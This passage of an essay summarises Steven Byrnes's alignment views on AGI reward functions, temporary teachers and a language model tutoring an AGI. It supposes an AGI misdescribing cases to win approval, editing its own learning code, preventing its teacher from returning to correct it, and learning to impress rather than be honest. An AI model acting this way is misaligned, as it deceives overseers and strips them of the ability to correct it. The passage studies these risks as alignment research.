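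The AGI could consult a language model instead, if its designers left one available. Byrnes anticipates this reply and says that language models do well on strange science-fiction cases because the internet is full of science fiction, but that the future will contain things as foreign to that text as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. The commenter who mentioned slavery is more hopeful, and points out that Claude Opus already reasons in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases. For such cases the commenter is probably right, and a language model that answered questions for years would be more useful than a concept programmers had fixed once. But the agent would have to want an honest answer. If it wanted the language model's approval, it would again gain by describing the case misleadingly.

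An agent may also stop its own desires from changing. A man halfway through a campaign to prevent nuclear war, for example, would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. An AGI could avoid experiences that would change its desires, or edit its own learning code, and Byrnes expects this of most AGIs with long-term goals. This could make a temporary teacher's lessons last, because an agent that had learned to value honesty might protect that value after the rewards stopped. But an agent that had learned the wrong lesson would protect that too, and might prevent the teacher from coming back to correct it.

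In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes presents the choice as a dilemma. If labels for good and bad keep updating the AGI's reactions, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels are wrong. If the updates stop, the AGI's understanding of the world will change until its old reactions no longer mean what they did. Byrnes also now thinks his 2025 account of compassion overemphasized the fact that some human reactions stop updating, since this by itself produces phobias and caution. In his view, compassion comes from rewarding the right thing, such as the belief that the aliens are happy.

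If he had to choose, he would mostly keep the updates going. Human societies already live with that risk, and he hopes an AGI would use its foresight to protect the values it considers important. That hope depends on the values already being good, so the AGI would still need a reward function that can produce good values.

### Why upbringing is a different case

Parents look like successful temporary teachers. They praise and scold for some years, and many of the lessons last after the child leaves home. Byrnes objects to the comparison because parents don't supply the child's reward function. Evolution built that into the child's brain, and parents and friends are part of the environment in which the child learns.

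He imagines a version of AlphaZero that learns only from games against hired human players. It would learn to exploit their weaknesses, sometimes in ways none of them had thought of, rather than imitate them or adopt their goals. If the players wanted to encourage a certain kind of move, they would have to lose on purpose whenever the program made it. This would teach the program nothing in games it was already sure to win. The players would also find it very hard to play just badly enough to reward a move that was nearly right.

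Praise affects most children because their steering subsystems make approval rewarding. An AGI without such a drive would treat a language model's praise the way AlphaZero treats an opponent's move, as important only for its consequences. Designers who want a language model to raise an AGI would therefore first have to write a reward function that makes the model's approval rewarding to the AGI.

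An AGI's designers could build in a wish for approval and choose whose approval counts. Byrnes notes that parents, by contrast, can't choose whom their teenagers admire. But he doubts that a wish for approval would be enough. If the AGI wants the approval of someone called Hugh, all its successes will involve Hugh approving but only some will involve honesty, so it will probably learn to make a good impression. The same would presumably happen with a language model in Hugh's place.

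Byrnes has more hope for virtues that grow out of something the agent already enjoys. Someone who loves the taste of wine may start to admire people who know about wine, and then take pride in becoming one of them. Byrnes thinks his own scruples about honesty grew out of a dislike of being confused in a similar way, and he would like to give an AGI the same dislike. He isn't sure how the mechanism works and calls the plan convoluted. He also admits he may like the plan partly because the AGI would resemble him.

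In that plan, a language model could tutor the young AGI by setting it puzzling problems, explaining things clearly and showing it examples of people who admit their mistakes. The dislike of confusion would have to be in the reward function before the tutoring began and stay there after it ended.
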